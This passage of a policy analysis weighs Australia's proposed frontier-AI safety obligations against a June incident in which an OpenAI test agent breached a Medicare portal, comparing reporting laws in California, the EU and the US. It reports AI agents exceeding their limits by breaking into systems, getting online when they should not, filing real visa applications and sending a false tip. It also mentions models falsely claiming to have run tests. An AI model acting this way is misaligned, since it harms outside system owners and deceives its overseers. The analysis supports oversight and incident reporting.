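The 72-hour limit is still a useful test of Services Australia's own speed. Its staff opened OpenAI's email at 2.12 pm on 11 September, so a deadline counted from then would have passed at 2.12 pm on 14 September, the day before the agency told the Directorate. If the 72 hours had started when staff confirmed the flaw, on 15 September, the agency would have met the deadline easily. A law with a short deadline therefore has to specify whether a company becomes "aware" of an incident when it first has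 good reason to suspect one or when it has finished checking.

Australia's data breach scheme covers only personal information, and no one has found that the agent read any. The scheme gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected breach, and OpenAI would have finished one day before that limit. If the new law allowed as long for an investigation, it would permit the delay that Albanese called unacceptable.

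California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, is closer to what Australia plans because it puts the duty on developers. But it covers only "critical safety incidents", which broadly involve death or injury, a catastrophic risk that comes about, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Californian officials said that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. That attack involved hundreds of agents breaking into 41 production servers, so a single agent's breach of a statistics portal would not have qualified either. Even a reportable case would have gone to emergency officials in California, who had no duty to pass it on to Canberra.

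In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance around the world. Australia should not copy one of those choices, the law's threshold, because it would exclude the incident that prompted the Australian plan.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The five-day limit comes from a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed. It applies to serious cyber security breaches, including cyber attacks, so it would suit the Medicare breach fairly well. However, the Act regulates models on the European market and largely excludes those that a developer uses only for research before release. The June model was internal, and its victim was in Australia.

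GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, which an internal model mostly carried out. The company may have reported it because GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, also took part, or it may have reported more than it had to. In either case, notifying the EU would not have alerted Services Australia that its form needed repair.

In August, the United States had no general federal duty to report such an incident, but it has since moved in the same direction as Australia. In October, after Anthropic disclosed its models' unintended actions on government websites, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the force put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the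 process. The guidance that three federal agencies published the next day was voluntary. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

California and the EU already had reporting laws for frontier developers, so Albanese's description of Australia as "the first mover in this space" is too generous. But neither law clearly covers a breach like this one, so Australia could be the first to write one that does.

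### The six obligations and the June breach

The first obligation, on security controls, is the most likely to have prevented the breach. It would apply during development, when the Medicare run took place. If it had required OpenAI to keep experimental agents off the live internet, or to have a second model check risky requests before the agent sent them, the agent would probably not have run any commands on the portal.

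But "security controls" is ambiguous. AI companies often use the phrase for measures that protect a model from outsiders, such as safeguards against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company could protect its model perfectly and still let it attack a government website. To prevent another Medicare breach, the law has to require controls that also protect other people from the model, including during training and testing.

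The risk management obligation could also have helped. OpenAI's staff knew by 26 May that agents were getting online when they shouldn't, and a legal duty to manage serious risks would have made that harder to ignore. But no reviewer would have flagged a question about skin medicines as dangerous, so the obligation would have worked only if OpenAI had assessed the whole programme of web research runs, including what an agent might do when a website refused its request.

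Independent evaluation might have caught the problem if the AI Safety Institute had tested the model on dull tasks with missing answers as well as on hacking exercises. But companies normally submit models for outside testing before release, and OpenAI never intended to release this one. The Institute would not have seen it unless the law covered internal models. Publishing a safety framework would have done little, since a company can publish a good framework and not follow it. The duty to respond to updated rules is useful over time but would have changed nothing in June.

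The reporting obligation would only have shortened the silence. Suppose that the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from the day it documented the breach. Counting from 19 June, the date of the breach in Australia:

54 days unnoticed + 3 days to report = 57 days

The email actually came on 10 September, 83 days after 19 June, so Services Australia would have heard 26 days earlier. Now suppose that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the breach within a day, but the company had still taken 29 days to report it:

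1 day unnoticed + 29 days to report = 30 days

Better monitoring would have saved 53 of the 83 days, about twice as many as the deadline. A law with only a deadline would even give careless companies an advantage, because the deadline never starts to run for a company that doesn't look. GovAI similarly points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government testers and AI firms' own disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. Australia should therefore treat monitoring as part of the first obligation, with its own standard for how quickly a company must notice that its agent has entered someone else's system.

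Reporting near misses could also have helped prevent the breach. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training tried to break into an internal service to get online and failed. If OpenAI had been required to report that attempt, and somebody had asked what would stop the next agent from trying the same thing on a public website, the company might have tightened its controls before the Medicare run. This is speculative, since a regulator would have had less than six weeks to act on one report among many, but it is the best argument for requiring companies to report near misses. Recommendation 4 includes near misses, but the published list of six obligations does not.

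A report also has to lead to an investigation. GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation after an incident. OpenAI's log of the Medicare run still appears to be private. A regulator with the power to demand the log could obtain it, but a duty to send a short notice within 72 hours would not require OpenAI to hand it over.

None of the six obligations covers the flaw in the government's own form, which was the other cause of the breach. Burke wants agencies to use AI "to find vulnerabilities before others do", according to White. In October, the government had to take several websites down and patch them after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. The portal's flaw was of a long-known kind, so a routine scan would have had a good chance of finding it. Services Australia could start such scans well before the regulator opens,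 without any new law.

### Defining misaligned behaviour

McGuirk describes "misaligned behavior" as behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The Medicare breach fits, since OpenAI classed the run as misaligned activity. But this definition has two serious problems as a legal test for what a company must report.

It covers too much, because models often do things their developers don't intend, such as inventing a source or claiming to have run a test they didn't run. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a small lapse like this. A developer with two billion runs would then have to send the government 200,000 reports, and officials could easily miss the one about a Medicare server.

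It also covers too little, because it depends on what the developer intended. In Irregular's hacking exercises, the models arguably did what the testers had asked, yet they broke into real companies' systems. A company that gave its agents vague instructions could argue that nothing they did conflicted with its intentions. Jason Kwon's phrase "not directed to" came close to that argument.

A better trigger would be what the model does to other people's systems. For example, a rule could require a company to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its model has got into, or changed, a computer system without the owner's permission. The Medicare breach clearly meets that test, as do the Irregular cases. The duty to report would apply whatever the developer or the model intended, even if the company hadn't finished its investigation.

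This definition still misses some conduct that a government would want to know about. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anyone can submit that form, so the model did not break into anything. The false murder tip in Philadelphia was similar. To cover such cases, the law would need a second trigger for a model that makes false or unauthorised submissions to a public authority or contacts real people under a false identity.

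Failed attempts could go into a regular summary, perhaps monthly, unless they show that a particular system is in danger. Under those rules, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach within days and include the failed attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare in the next summary. It would not have had to judge for itself whether the Institute's case was too minor to disclose.

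The law also has to specify who receives the report. The third obligation is to notify the Australian government, which works when the victim is a federal agency. But if an agent breaches a private hospital, the hospital needs to know first, because only it can fix the vulnerability. A company should have to notify both the government and the victim, through a channel that someone monitors at all hours.

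### Foreign companies

An Australian regulator would have little direct power over a test run in California. It couldn't search OpenAI's offices or seize its logs, and it would often depend on the company to tell it about an incident.

The regulator's leverage would come from the Australian market. OpenAI has customers and staff in Australia and is helping to build a data centre in Sydney, so it has a lot to lose by defying the law. McGuirk points to the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, created in 2015. Since December 2025, it has enforced the ban on under-16s holding accounts on popular social media platforms, many of them foreign-owned.

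In 2023 the Commissioner fined X, the American social media company, A$610,500 for failing to answer questions properly, and X fought the case until it lost an appeal in 2025. In 2024 the Commissioner tried to make X hide a video of a stabbing from users worldwide, but the Federal Court declined to extend a temporary order and the Commissioner dropped the case. Australian courts seem willing to penalise a foreign company for ignoring an Australian regulator, but less willing to impose orders that take effect worldwide. They would probably enforce a duty to report intrusions into Australian systems. They may be more hesitant about a rule on how OpenAI trains its models in San Francisco, although Australia could make compliance a condition of doing business in Australia.

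The plan is weakest against a developer that does no business in Australia, because the regulator would have nothing to withhold from such a developer, whose agents could reach the portal just as easily.

### Fines and expertise

Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who wants executives to face criminal liability, argues that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". Small fixed fines would support his argument. California's law caps penalties at US$1 million per violation, roughly what OpenAI has been spending every two days to search its old records. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with A$50 billion in revenue, that would be up to A$1.5 billion, enough to concern any board. The Australian government has not published an amount, so it is too early to tell whether Walsh's objection applies to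 this plan.

The regulator needs only two dates to prove that a report was late. Proving that a company's containment was inadequate is harder, because the question is technical and the company has most of the evidence and experts. Without skilled staff of its own, the regulator may end up fining companies for late reports but not for poor containment.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, raised the same worry in November. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society wants the government to set capability requirements for anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates serious incidents. It stands to gain from more jobs and standards for its members, but events in 2026 support its case. Even specialists such as Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute ran tests in which models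 harmed outsiders, and inexperienced testers in Canberra could cause similar harm.

The government could reduce the problem by sharing work with its British counterpart and accepting evaluations from approved outside groups such as METR. It could also start with the duties that need the least expertise. A reporting rule, for example, mainly requires a staffed phone line and people who know which agency to call next.

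### The cost to investment

Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards, according to So, but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She said the country must "attract training compute", and saw copyright licensing, not safety rules, as the main obstacle to doing so.

Arabia is right that a regulator has more influence over a company that trains its models in the country, because it can inspect the site and the company can't easily leave. But "only if" is too strong, since the eSafety Commissioner regulates platforms that develop their products overseas. Training in Australia would also not have prevented the June breach if OpenAI had used the same test setup in a Sydney data centre.

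The reporting duty should be a small burden on frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome one, and the White House is demanding immediate disclosure in the United States. The standards would mostly not affect smaller Australian firms, because they are for frontier companies. Independent evaluation could be a greater burden if companies had to wait for the Institute before releasing a model, and some might then launch later in Australia than elsewhere.

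Delay may be the greater risk. The safety standards are part of a wider bill that also covers copyright and renewable energy for data centres. AI companies and Australian writers and musicians want opposite things on copyright, so a reporting rule that the main developers already accept could have to wait until that dispute is settled. The government could avoid this by introducing the rule in a separate, short bill.
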